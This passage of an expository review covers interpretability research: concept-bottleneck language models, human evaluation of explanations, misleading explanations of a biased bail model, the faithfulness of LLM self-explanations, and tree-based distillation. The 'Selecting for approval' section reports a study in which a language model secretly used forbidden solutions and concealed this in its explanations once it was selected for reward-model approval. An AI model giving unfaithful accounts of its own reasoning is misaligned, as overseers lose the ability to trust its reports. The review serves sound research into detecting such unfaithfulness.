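The range of the comparison is also narrow. The listed budgets run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50, although Guide Labs describes its sweeps as covering three orders of magnitude. Models with and without concepts overlap only between 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰, a factor of ten. Steerling used 7.6 × 10²², which is 760 times the largest budget for a model without concepts, and it has no counterpart without them. Its loss was 2.72, compared with 2.61 predicted from the small models. The sweeps show no sign of a growing disadvantage from concepts over the range where both kinds of model exist, but they are weak evidence about larger models.

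Guide Labs also found that interpretability improved with more computation, as measured by concept contribution, the match between concepts and names, the accuracy of concept detection, and the separation of named from unnamed concepts. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that larger models detect and separate concepts better, while more training text improves the match between concepts and names. During Steerling's own training, however, the match peaked near 4 in the first third of the main run and then slipped, and the separation got much worse in the last third, which Guide Labs attributes to its training schedule.

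People usually expect larger models to be harder to understand. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the gap between what models can do and what people know about their internal mechanisms may widen as models grow. This warning is compatible with Guide Labs' results, because the company's four metrics all describe the concept module at the end of the network. They don't measure how well anyone understands the layers that compute h, which grow with the model. Guide Labs says it doesn't claim the entire model is understandable.

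### Steerling's benchmark scores

Guide Labs compared Steerling with six open models of similar size, each trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. The scores are percentages, and the average covers seven benchmarks. MMLU tests knowledge of many subjects, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Average | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 46.4 | 44.4 |
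| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 45.9 | 13.1 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 48.2 | 17.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 65.4 | 48.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 64.3 | 46.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 65.9 | 70.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 63.7 | 67.5 |

The six models average 57.8, which puts Steerling about 11%, or six points, behind. Steerling is ahead of the two weakest models and 8 to 16 points behind the other four. Without GSM8K, the two weakest models would also beat it, by a point or two. Steerling's final stage of training included a large amount of mathematics, so its lead over those two is probably due more to the choice of data than to concepts.

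These scores show that a model with a concept module can be about as capable as ordinary open models from a few years ago, but not how much the module reduces capability. Steerling used less computation than the others, which would lower its scores even if the module had no effect. It also had different data, and an early training schedule that Guide Labs blames for a decline in MMLU. Any of these differences could account for a six-point gap or hide a larger one.

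### Can the costs be compared?

Each project makes a different part of the network readable and reports its cost in different units.

| Design | What a person can read | What stays opaque | Measure of interpretability | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of concept bottleneck experts | The formulas from concepts to answer | How the network detects concepts and selects a formula | Number and form of the formulas | Little or no accuracy, with suitable formulas |
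| Weight-sparse transformer | Every connection in the circuit for one simple task | Most of what the other weights do | Edges per circuit | Much more computation for the same loss |
| Steerling-8B | What each named concept adds to a token's score | How the network detects concepts, the unnamed concepts and the residual | Four scores for the concept module | Benchmark scores about 11% below models trained with more computation |

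Researchers could compare the capability penalties of the two language models by measuring how much extra computation each needs to reach the same loss as an ordinary transformer trained on the same data. For Steerling, this would mean training a second eight-billion-weight model without concepts. The concept bottlenecks for images would need a different measure, such as accuracy lost on a fixed set of photographs.

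The gains in interpretability are harder to convert to a common measure. Steerling's layers are dense, so its circuits are probably as large as any other dense model's, and it would show little or no gain on OpenAI's measure. The sparse models have no named concepts, so Guide Labs' metrics don't apply to them. Neither result would mean that one model is easier to understand, because someone who wants to know which topics influenced an answer needs different information from someone who wants to know how the model counts brackets.

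Researchers could compare designs by measuring how often people given each design's explanation correctly predict what the model will do on new inputs, compared with people who have seen only the model's past answers. The bracket experiment was an informal version of this test, in which the researchers themselves were the participants and the result was a single failure to predict the model's behavior.

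## What goes wrong when people are the judges of explanations?

Researchers can test an explanation by seeing whether people who read it predict the model's behavior better, but it is easier to ask people whether they understand and trust it. In *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, Herman (2017) argued that using people to evaluate explanations can gradually and unintentionally make the explanations less faithful to the models they describe. The paper reports no experiment, so evidence for or against this claim has to come from other work.

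### Descriptive and persuasive explanations

Herman calls the type of model used for explaining, such as a decision tree or a GAM, the explanation vehicle. A vehicle can include a fixed limit on complexity, such as trees fewer than ten levels deep. An explanation strategy is the vehicle plus the objective, constraints and settings the algorithm needed to produce the explanation. If the bank explains its ensemble with a tree of at most eight leaves, that type of tree is its vehicle. Its strategy might be to find the one that agrees with the ensemble on the most past applicants.

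That strategy would be descriptive, because it aims for the highest fidelity its vehicle allows. A persuasive strategy gives up some of that fidelity, often to suit the user's preferences, knowledge or way of thinking. Herman links descriptive explanations with transparency and persuasive ones with trust and understanding, and considers both important. A persuasive explanation need not be dishonest. Herman says one of the most common ways to make an explanation persuasive is to shorten it so that people can take it in.

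Whether an explanation is descriptive or persuasive depends on how the bank defines its vehicle. If the vehicle is "trees with at most eight leaves", the best eight-leaf tree is descriptive, even if it agrees with the ensemble on only 80% of applicants. The same tree is persuasive if the vehicle is "trees of any size", because a larger tree would be more faithful. The distinction is clearest when the bank fixes the size first and then checks whether it has given up any more fidelity to please the reader.

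### How the bias could build up

Herman's argument starts from a mismatch between how researchers build explanations and how they judge them. Most methods keep explanations simple, as LIME does by limiting the number of features. Researchers then judge the explanations by broader standards, such as whether users trust them or can do a task with them.

People's responses to an explanation depend on more than its size. Herman says that users better understand and trust models that match their expectations. When those expectations are wrong, an explanation can score higher in an evaluation by repeating the users' mistake, even if that makes it less faithful or more complex.

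Suppose the bank's loan officers believe that people who often change jobs tend to default, while the ensemble relies mainly on missed payments. One eight-leaf tree splits on missed payments and agrees with the ensemble on 95% of applicants. Another eight-leaf tree splits on job changes and agrees on 90%. The officers may well find the second tree more convincing. If they do, and the bank asks them to choose, it loses five percentage points of fidelity without getting a simpler tree.

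Herman expects publication bias to amplify the effect, because methods that people rate highly get published and other researchers then copy them. This can happen without anyone knowing that a method scored well because it appealed to its users' beliefs. Herman calls the underlying cause "implicit human cognitive bias", meaning traits shared by human users that affect how well an explanation system performs. Researchers would eventually lose control over how much fidelity they gave up for approval, and could not offer a purely descriptive explanation even to an auditor who asked for one.

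Machine translation researchers also rely on human judges. Herman thinks they can tolerate this bias better because they define success as matching human performance, while an explanation has to match a machine's behavior.

Herman says the argument depends on whether users' traits and expectations predict trust or comprehension. Herman also says studies have shown that expectations do, but cites none at that point.

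### The preference for simple explanations

Psychologists have closely studied a preference people share for simpler explanations. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked students to diagnose an alien with two symptoms. One disease could cause both symptoms, and two other diseases could each cause one. When students weren't told how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease as the most satisfying explanation.

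That choice may have been sensible, because catching one disease is usually more likely than catching two, and 39% of the students who chose the one-disease explanation said they thought it more probable. But in later experiments Lombrozo told participants how common each disease was, and they still preferred the two-disease explanation only when the information clearly favoured it, by odds of at least four to one. Participants who chose the one-disease explanation when it was unlikely also tended to overestimate how common that disease was.

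Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, in *Inside Ockham's Razor*, looked for a mechanism in three studies with 982 people. They used examples like an antique clock that runs slow and skips hours. Fault A would cause both problems, while faults B and C would each cause one. Suppose each fault is present in 80% of clocks, independently of the others. The full explanations are then "A, but not B or C" and "B and C, but not A", with probabilities

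0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 3.2% and 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 12.8%

The complex explanation is four times as probable. But someone who ignores the absent faults compares 80% for A with 64% for B and C together, and picks the simple one. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo found that people tend to reason this way, even when the options state the absences. The tendency weakened when the scenario made the absences matter, for example by giving them effects of their own.

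People don't always prefer simpler explanations. In an experiment with 544 adults, *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* found that the preference was strong, modest or reversed depending on how the causes and effects were connected. *How Does Explanatory Virtue Determine Probability Estimation?* reports that simplicity had little or no effect on people's probability estimates, perhaps because the researchers had told them the joint probabilities. Showing users an explanation's fidelity alongside it might similarly reduce the influence of simplicity on their judgments, but none of these experiments involved explanations of a machine learning model.

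They also measure simplicity as the number of causes behind an event, which is only loosely related to the number of leaves in a decision tree. A preference for simplicity is the less worrying part of Herman's diagnosis, because researchers can measure complexity and adjust for it more easily than they can measure how well an explanation fits what its readers already think.

### Law students and a biased bail model

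Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether an explanation can lead people to trust a model they would reject if they saw how it worked. They used records of about 32,000 US defendants released on bail to build a model that predicted who would flee or commit another crime. First they asked 47 law students, all at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions, which of the 37 recorded features such a model should use. The students' top choices to leave out were race and gender, and their top choices to include were previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court.

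Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the reverse, using race and gender and ignoring the other two. The model was a readable set of if-then rules, so they could show the model itself to some of the students and measure how much those students trusted it. The other students saw only an explanation of the model.

To produce the explanations, they adapted a method called MUSE, which searches for a short set of nested rules. MUSE maximises a weighted sum of fidelity and countable measures of simplicity, such as the number of conditions and the overlap between rules. They made its explanations misleading with only two changes: they removed every candidate rule that mentioned an unwanted feature, and they added to the sum a count of the wanted features that appeared.

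In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw either the model or one of three explanations and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation 1 | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
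| Explanation 2 | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation 3 | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, so one or two people could account for the difference between 70% and 88%, but not for the much larger difference between 10% and either of those figures. The students' written reasons also showed that their trust depended mainly on whether race and gender appeared. They had all read a warning that the explanations described correlations, not causes.

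This is good evidence for Herman's claim that people reward explanations that suit their expectations, since the explanation with the highest fidelity was the least trusted of the three. Herman also expected more persuasive explanations to be less faithful, but explanation 3 is only 0.7 points less faithful than explanation 2, because other features in the records carry much of the same information as race and gender.

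Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can match all of a model's predictions and still identify the wrong feature as their basis. In their example, two features always have the same value. The model predicts "yes" when the second feature is at least zero, but the explanation applies that rule to the first feature, so the predictions are always the same. Rudin raised this problem about COMPAS.

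They also show how close to perfect a misleading explanation can get in general. Call a model or explanation acceptable if it includes the features users want and leaves out the ones they object to. Let L be the share of cases on which the best unrestricted explanation disagrees with the black box, and ε_R the share on which the best acceptable black box disagrees with it. Let ε_A be the extra disagreement that comes from explaining that acceptable black box acceptably. Then some acceptable explanation disagrees with the original black box on at most

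L + 2ε_R + ε_A

of cases. If L and ε_R are both 1% and ε_A is zero, the limit is 3%. Anyone who trusts explanations with at least 97% fidelity could then accept a description that hides the model's use of race.

This is a problem for Herman's distinction as well as for user studies. Herman says descriptive explanations best serve transparency because they have the highest fidelity. But when two explanations are equally faithful, a descriptive strategy gives no reason to prefer the one that names the right features.

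Lakkaraju and Bastani set out to mislead, but the same result could easily happen by accident, which was Herman's concern. A developer who tried several settings of MUSE and kept the explanation that users trusted most would end up with explanation 3, and might sincerely believe it was the best.

In a follow-up, six other students from the group could explore several explanations of the same model and use MUSE to ask questions such as how the model treats defendants of different races. Only one trusted the model. Six people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result suggests that the earlier students' trust came partly from seeing a single explanation that someone else had chosen.

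### When language models explain themselves

Language models can write explanations of their own answers, and these are usually fluent enough to please a reader. Their fidelity is hard to measure because a paragraph of text doesn't make predictions to compare with the model's. Researchers instead ask whether the text is faithful (it reflects what determined the answer) and plausible (people find it coherent and convincing). Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, adds utility, or whether the explanation helps users achieve their goal. Sun treats the three as complementary and warns that plausibility and utility are not enough, since a persuasive explanation can still misdescribe the model.

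One partial test of faithfulness is to have people read an explanation and predict how the model will answer related questions. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which GPT-4 answers that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Muslim-majority countries don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it answers the opposite.

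Chen and colleagues collected four explanations for each question, two from GPT-3.5 and two from GPT-4. They measured how often people's predictions from each explanation matched the model's answers, and separately asked people to rate its plausibility. The two measures had almost no correlation (0.012). Two people's plausibility ratings of the same explanation correlated much more strongly, at 0.388. Chen and colleagues conclude that training models to win human approval may not make their explanations more informative.

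The agreement between raters shows that the plausibility scores contain a real signal, but not that the other measure does. That measure relies on only a few test questions per explanation, so it is noisy. Noise pushes a correlation towards zero, so the true correlation may be somewhat stronger than 0.012. The result still gives no reason to use plausibility ratings instead of testing predictions.

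*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports a similar test with 28 people. Participants saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer, predicted its answer to a follow-up question, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They did this first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, while accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. With 700 predictions in each phase, the improvement was about 14 more correct answers, which could be chance.

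Hong and Roth read their results more favourably, as evidence that explanations can help users understand a model. The explanations did help some participants, mostly when the explanation stated a rule that also applied to the follow-up question. In other cases, a plausible detail led a participant to change a right answer to a wrong one. One read an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and wrongly inferred how GPT-4 would answer about police officers. Some of the extra confidence may also come from seeing the material a second time. Even so, anyone who judged these explanations by participants' confidence would have greatly overestimated what they had learned.

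Human ratings and faithfulness can also fall together. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) studied quantization, which shrinks a model by storing its weights less precisely. Ratings of trustworthiness and coherence from 48 people fell by up to 8.5%, and automatic measures of faithfulness fell by up to 3.9%. This is compatible with Herman's argument, because damaging a model can make everything it writes worse. Herman was concerned with people choosing explanations by how much they like them.

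These explanations do contain some information. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that explanations from the best models corrected about a third of the wrong predictions made by other language models. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) is less encouraging about unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts. Models trained to explain themselves gave confident, specific, but often wrong accounts of what would have changed their answers. These accounts helped weak predictor models but made strong ones less accurate. Neither result shows how people would have rated the explanations.

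Users have little chance of correcting for unfaithfulness themselves. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes faithfulness as extremely difficult for users, or even developers, to evaluate. Nine people interviewed for that research thought ChatGPT's responses were somewhat faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers, for instance because the responses cited sources or went step by step. Three others, who all knew a lot about language models, firmly rejected the idea. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) adds that language models tend to agree with their users, which may make people more likely to accept explanations that match their existing beliefs. The loan officers in the earlier example had to be shown a tree that suited them, whereas a language model can write a suitable explanation for each officer.

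### Selecting for approval

The drift that Herman expected among researchers can happen faster during training. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, which scores each response in place of a human judge. The reward model receives only the text, so it can't check whether an explanation matches what the language model actually did.

In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) gave a language model with eight billion weights maths problems and a "math book" containing the solutions, which they told it not to use. It used them anyway, as its accuracy fell by 18 points when they replaced the relevant solution with an unrelated one. The reward model gave correct answers high scores, but lower ones if the response mentioned consulting the book.

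They then generated 16 responses to each problem and kept the one with the highest score. Accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of responses that mentioned using the book fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. The higher accuracy doesn't prove that the model copied more, because the reward model favours correct answers however the model reaches them. In a second experiment, they trained the model on the reward model's preferences, using both the maths problems and a test of gender stereotypes about jobs. In seven of eight comparisons, the forbidden information affected the answers more than before, while the share of responses that mentioned using it rose by less or fell.

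So when a judge sees only the explanation, selecting for the judge's approval can widen the gap between a model's behavior and how its explanations describe it, even though nobody asks for a false explanation. The experiment used a reward model instead of people, and its instructions deliberately made honesty conflict with a high score. The effect is probably weaker where the judge would approve of an honest explanation just as much.

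The strongest evidence for Herman's argument therefore shows that people's approval depends on things other than fidelity. Some evidence also suggests that selecting for approval makes explanations less faithful. The idea that researchers have moved toward more persuasive methods by copying one another is still a conjecture. Testing it would mean comparing the fidelity of explanation methods published over many years, at equal complexity, and checking whether the methods people rated highly were the ones other researchers imitated.

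### Why people still have to take part

If people were left out of the evaluation, an explanation could score well without helping anyone understand the model. Chen and colleagues point out that a model's raw weights describe it with perfect faithfulness, but almost nobody can learn anything from them. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that a faithful explanation may be too technical for users to act on. Herman agrees that explanations have to work for people, and both remedies in the 2017 paper keep users involved. One adapts a faithful explanation to users in a separate step, and the other includes users' traits in the objective.

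The effect of a reader's false beliefs depends on what researchers ask the reader to do. If they ask whether an explanation is convincing, those beliefs can raise its score. If they ask for a prediction of the model's next answer, they can check it against what the model does, so a false belief helps only when the model happens to act as if it were true. Herman's criticism applies to both trust and comprehension, but it is much more serious for trust.

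Prediction tests can still miss a misleading explanation if the test cases are ordinary. Someone who memorised explanation 3 would predict the bail model correctly for about 98% of defendants and never discover that it used race. A test that showed the same defendant twice, changing only the recorded race, would reveal the model's use of race. Hong and Roth also found that the effect of explanations on people's accuracy ranged from a loss of two points to a gain of six, depending on how they had altered the original question.

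Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Explanations*, responded to Herman by proposing how to compare explanation methods. They separate interpretability from completeness. An explanation is more complete when it lets people anticipate a system's behaviour in more situations. Listing every operation in a neural network would be perfectly complete, but a well-known image classifier performs about ten billion operations on each picture, too many for a person to follow. They want researchers to judge a method along the whole curve from its most interpretable explanation to its most complete, instead of at one point.

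For example, suppose the bank compares two methods for turning its ensemble into a tree. With five leaves, the first method's tree has 85% fidelity and the second's has 80%. With 50 leaves, the first has 90% and the second has 98%. A study that showed loan officers only the small trees would favour the first method, but an auditor with a week to spare would be much better off with the second. The full curve shows both results and how much fidelity the bank loses each time it shortens the tree. This gives researchers back some of the control that Herman feared they would lose.

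Gilpin and colleagues also answer one of Herman's ethical questions, about when it is wrong to adjust an explanation to persuade people. They call it "fundamentally unethical" to simplify a description to increase trust if users can't understand its limitations, and worse to optimise it to hide undesirable features of the system. By that standard, the bank could reasonably give the loan officers a five-leaf tree if it told them how often the tree's predictions differed from the ensemble's and let them see a larger tree.

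But they read Herman as warning mainly about a bias towards simpler descriptions, and their curve is best suited to that problem. It doesn't help much with explanations that readers approve of because they match the readers' beliefs. The three bail explanations have the same form and nearly the same fidelity, so they would fall at almost the same point on the curve, even though 10% of the students who read one of them trusted the model and 88% of those who read another did.

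## Can an explanation be made accurate first and simplified for people afterwards?

Yes, and this order lets researchers measure how much fidelity they lose by simplifying. But an explanation cut down from a larger one can be much less faithful than the best explanation of the same size. Herman suggested this approach in 2017 as the first of two remedies for the bias that human judges can introduce.

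### Herman's two steps

In Herman's proposal, researchers choose a form of explanation, such as decision trees, and a set of features that people can understand. They first fit the most faithful explanation they can within those choices, however long it is. They then adapt it to its users' ways of thinking, preferences and expertise. Herman treats complexity as something researchers adjust for the reader, so they shorten the explanation in this second step.

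Herman gives the example of a decision tree that CART has grown to a depth of 40. Nobody could understand a tree that deep, so the researcher removes every node deeper than 10. Each shortened branch then ends in a leaf that gives the most common answer among the cases that reach it. A tree of depth 10 can still have 1,024 leaves, so a bank would probably cut further. Some researchers already controlled complexity this way, and Herman proposed handling users' other needs in the same separate step.

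If F₁ is the explanation's fidelity after the first step and F₂ its fidelity after the second, the final disagreement with the black box splits into two parts:

1 − F₂ = (1 − F₁) + (F₁ − F₂)

Suppose the bank's full tree agrees with its ensemble on 98% of applicants and the shortened tree agrees on 85%. Then 2 points of the shortened tree's disagreement come from fitting the tree, and the other 13 come from shortening it for the loan officers.

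Herman expects the separation to make research faster and cheaper. Scoring the first step only requires comparing two sets of predictions, so people who develop fitting methods can skip user studies. People who study users can test different alterations of one fitted explanation, without confusing their effects with those of the vehicle. The separation also gives researchers back some control. If the loan officers insisted on a tree that matched their beliefs about job changes, the bank could measure how much fidelity was lost and still give an auditor the unaltered tree.

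### Fitting an explanation to a black box

The usual way to carry out the first step is to train an explanation model (the student) on the outputs of the black box (the teacher), which is called distillation. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, trained GAMs to copy neural networks. They ran each network on T cases, ignored the true outcomes, and chose the GAM's curves to minimise

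(1/T) × Σₜ [ F(xₜ) − F̂(xₜ) ]²

where F is the teacher's score for a case and F̂ is the student's. For yes-or-no outcomes they used the network's score before it becomes a probability, so the student also learns how confident the teacher is.

They tested the students for fidelity and, separately, for predictive accuracy. On credit records from the scoring company FICO, the network had an AUC of 0.794 and one of its students had 0.795. On risk scores from an online lender, the typical error was 1.91 for the network and 2.34 for the student. On bike rentals, it was 0.38 for the network and 0.98 for the student. These students had one curve per feature, so they could capture the effect of a combination of features only as far as separate curves could imitate it.

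Tan and colleagues also checked the explanations in two ways that didn't depend on people's opinions of them. First, they added 1 to the recorded bike rentals whenever humidity was between 55 and 65, then retrained the network. The student's humidity curve showed a bump in that range. The second check used the FICO data, where 16 features were supposed to push the score steadily in one direction. The student showed that one of them, the time since the most recent credit account was opened, pushed it the wrong way. When they varied that feature in the network's inputs, 70% of the predictions moved in the same wrong direction.

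Writing an accurate explanation model can now take minutes. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model wrote explanation models for clinical risk models that it could only query, taking a median of 16 minutes. Its explanation models reproduced an average of 97.6% of the variation in the risk models' scores, compared with 95.9% for a version built by an analyst.

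### A tree that fails when it is cut

The second step can lose far more fidelity than a short explanation requires. In the earlier debts example, the ensemble refuses applicants who have a steady income or heavy debts, but not both. If we call these two facts x₁ and x₂, the ensemble's output is x₁ XOR x₂. Suppose each fact is true of half the applicants, independently of the other. Suppose also that a third fact, x₃, is whether the person applied by phone. The ensemble doesn't use x₃, but in the bank's records it happens to match the ensemble's output 60% of the time.

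CART is greedy, meaning it chooses the split that helps most right away. As before, neither income nor debts helps by itself, but splitting on x₃ gives a tree that is right 60% of the time, so CART starts there. If it continues, it then splits each branch on income and debts, one after the other. The finished tree has eight leaves and a depth of three, and it always agrees with the ensemble.

Cutting the tree to a depth of two removes the third question, and the second is useless without it. The tree then predicts from x₃ alone, which is right 60% of the time. But a tree of depth two that uses only income and debts is right every time.

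| Explanation | Leaves | Agreement with the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Full greedy tree | 8 | 100% |
| Full tree cut to depth two | 4 | 60% |
| Full tree with the best choice of branches cut | 4 | 70% |
| Best tree of depth two | 4 | 100% |

Herman's subtraction would show a loss of 40 points, and the bank might conclude that short explanations of this ensemble are bad. To see why that is wrong, let F* be the highest fidelity that any tree of the smaller size can reach. The loss in the second step is then

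F₁ − F₂ = (F₁ − F*) + (F* − F₂)

The first bracket is the loss from using a short tree, which is zero here. The second is the loss from making the short tree by cutting down a longer one, and it accounts for all 40 points. The bank can't separate the two losses unless it also searches for the best short tree.

Even 60% agreement overstates how well the cut tree explains the ensemble. The tree's answer changes whenever x₃ changes, but x₃ has no effect on the ensemble's answer. If the bank invented applicants and set x₃ at random, the agreement would fall to 50%, the same as guessing.

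The large tree contains the good small one, because each branch under x₃ tests income and debts and classifies every applicant correctly. A second step that could replace the whole tree with one of these branches would lose no accuracy. The problem therefore comes from cutting only from the bottom, and Herman's proposal allows other changes.

With more irrelevant features, greedy growth can fail before there is an accurate tree to cut back. *Universal guarantees for decision tree induction via a higher-order splitting criterion* (Blanc, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) describes a function that depends on two of n random yes-or-no features in the same XOR pattern. A tree with four leaves can represent it exactly, but no single feature helps predict the output, so a greedy method may build on the order of 2ⁿ leaves before it does better than guessing. With 20 features, that is about a million leaves.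 The paper proposes scoring features by how well small groups of them predict the output together. In the bank's example, this would favour income and debts over x₃.

The bank could also run its ensemble on any applicant it invents. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2019), in *Top-down induction of decision trees*, analyse a method that splits first on the most influential feature, the one whose change most often changes the output. Changing income or debts always changes the ensemble's output and changing x₃ never does, so this method finds the four-leaf tree. But Blanc, Lange and Tan prove that for some functions whose smallest tree has s leaves, the method builds one with roughly s^(log s) leaves.

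### The loss on real data

The XOR example is an extreme case. Van der Linden, Vos and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?*, compared CART with a search for the best tree on 109 real data sets. CART chooses each split without looking ahead, so growing a tree to depth four gives the same result as growing a deeper one and cutting it back to that depth. At depths of three, four and five, the best trees were more accurate than CART's by an average of 1.3, 1.6 and 1.7 percentage points. With no depth limit, CART was slightly more accurate than the best trees of depth five, but its trees were five times as large.

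These trees predicted real outcomes, which are noisy, whereas a black box usually gives the same output for the same input. The test closest to explaining a black box used noiseless data, which van der Linden and colleagues generated from random trees of depth three. Greedy trees levelled off at 98% accuracy even with a depth limit of four, while the best trees reached 100%. More data didn't close the gap, so a bank couldn't close it just by running its ensemble on more invented applicants.

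Sometimes the two-step approach works very well. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) turned random forests into single trees that give the same answer for every possible input, so F₁ is exactly 100%. Across six data sets, the trees had an average of 567 leaves. Vidal and colleagues then removed every split that had training cases on only one side, which left an average of 33 leaves, fewer than the forests had in total. Accuracy on new cases fell from 80.4% to 80.3%. On the FICO credit data, the tree shrank from 71 leaves to 16 with no change in accuracy.

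Their second step is safe because it removes only distinctions that no training case needs, such as a rule for pregnant men. It can't make a tree shorter than the training cases require, and on a diabetes data set the tree still had 79 leaves. The forests were also small, with ten trees of at most eight leaves each. Finding the smallest exact copy is NP-hard, and the computing time grew exponentially with the number of features.

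Vidal and colleagues checked the pruned trees' predictive accuracy on new cases, but this doesn't establish their fidelity to the original model on those cases. *PINE* (2026), on shrinking boosted ensembles, reports that several pruning methods kept accuracy close to the original's but differed substantially in how often the pruned ensembles gave the same answers as the original. Anyone who simplifies an explanation therefore needs to compare it with the black box again.

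### Searching for a short explanation directly

The alternative is to search for a short, faithful explanation in one step. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) writes this goal as LIME's formula with an adjustable weight on complexity. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, points out that programs that search for optimal sparse trees could do this if researchers gave them the black box's outputs in place of the true outcomes. On the XOR example, such a program would return the four-leaf tree.

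A direct search keeps the control that Herman wanted, because the bank can run it at several sizes and see how fidelity falls as the tree gets smaller. Fitting the large tree as well would still be useful. If the best eight-leaf tree agrees with the ensemble on 85% of applicants, the bank needs F₁ to know whether more leaves would help or whether trees of any size do badly.

The direct search works only if the bank can express what its users need as a formula. It can count leaves, but it may have no formula for whether a refused applicant would understand a letter. In that case, the bank needs a second step.

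### Scoring the first step without people

For trees, the bank can measure fidelity by counting how often the tree agrees with the model. Many popular explanations don't make predictions, so their fidelity can't be measured this way. Selbæk and Hammer (2026) solve this in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* by rebuilding the model's predictions from the explanation. Their method is an automatic version of asking people to predict what a model will do.

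They tested four methods. A partial dependence plot shows the average prediction when one feature takes a given value and the others stay as they are in the data. Accumulated local effects, or ALE, adds up how predictions change over small steps in a feature. SHAP divides each prediction among the features using a rule from game theory. The fourth method is LIME. The first two produce a curve for each feature. For SHAP and LIME, Selbæk and Hammer made curves by averaging each feature's contributions over cases with similar values. To predict a new case, they read each curve at the case's value and added the results:

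g(x) = a + c₁(x₁) + c₂(x₂) + … + cₙ(xₙ)

They set only the constant a and didn't adjust the curves. No trained student could make up for a bad explanation, so a good score must come from the explanation itself. The score is R², the share of the variation in the black box's predictions that g reproduces on new cases. A score of 0 means g does no better than always giving the average prediction.

On 13 real data sets with four types of black-box model, SHAP had an average score of 0.80, ALE 0.71, partial dependence 0.70 and LIME 0.54. When Selbæk and Hammer shuffled the values along each curve, all four scores fell below zero, so the scores depend on what the explanation contains.

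The ranking depends on whether the features are correlated. Selbæk and Hammer prove that when features are independent, adding up partial dependence curves gives the best possible summary with one curve per feature. SHAP was slightly worse than partial dependence on all five artificial data sets with independent features, by 0.005 on average. On the real data, where features are correlated, SHAP was better on 12 of the 13 sets, by an average of 0.096. Partial dependence has trouble with correlated features because it evaluates the model on combinations that hardly exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job.

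In the XOR example, all the partial dependence curves are flat, so R² is zero, even though the curves are correct averages. The score is zero because one curve per feature can't describe an XOR, but R² alone can't distinguish this limitation from errors in the curves. A GAM distilled from the ensemble would reproduce 4% of the variation, but only by using x₃, which the ensemble ignores.

### Metrics that prefer damaged explanations

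Selbæk and Hammer also tested the metrics that researchers use to score explanations. They damaged explanations by adding three levels of noise to the curves or shuffling their values, then checked how often each metric rated the intact version better. Random choice would pick the intact version 50% of the time.

| Metric | Preferred the intact explanation, all damage | Shuffled curves only |
|---|---|---|
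| Faithfulness correlation | 98.0% | 99.8% |
| Rebuilt predictions (R²) | 96.7% | 99.5% |
| Max-sensitivity | 95.8% | 95.6% |
| Infidelity | 73.8% | 34.7% |
| Sparseness | 34.6% | 29.1% |
| Complexity | 32.4% | 28.3% |

Selbæk and Hammer's own metric did about as well as the best existing one. Sparseness and complexity usually rated the damaged explanation as better. Both give better scores to explanations that concentrate on a few features, and random noise tends to exaggerate some feature by chance. Infidelity worked when the damage was noise but not when it was shuffling. They think it mainly measures the size of the effects, which shuffling leaves unchanged.

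This matters for Herman's proposal, which relies on scoring the first step with a formula. Leaving people out of the scoring doesn't make the score valid, and a researcher who picked explanations by sparseness would often pick the worse one. Researchers also want sparseness because it helps the reader, so in Herman's scheme it belongs in the second step.

### An explained black box or a GAM?

On the eight data sets with yes-or-no outcomes, Selbæk and Hammer also measured how well the rebuilt predictors matched the real outcomes. The average AUC was 0.917 for the black boxes, 0.900 for a GAM trained directly on the outcomes, and 0.895 for the predictor rebuilt from SHAP. They take this as some evidence against Rudin's advice to use interpretable models, because a bank could keep the black box's accuracy and still have an explanation nearly as informative as the GAM.

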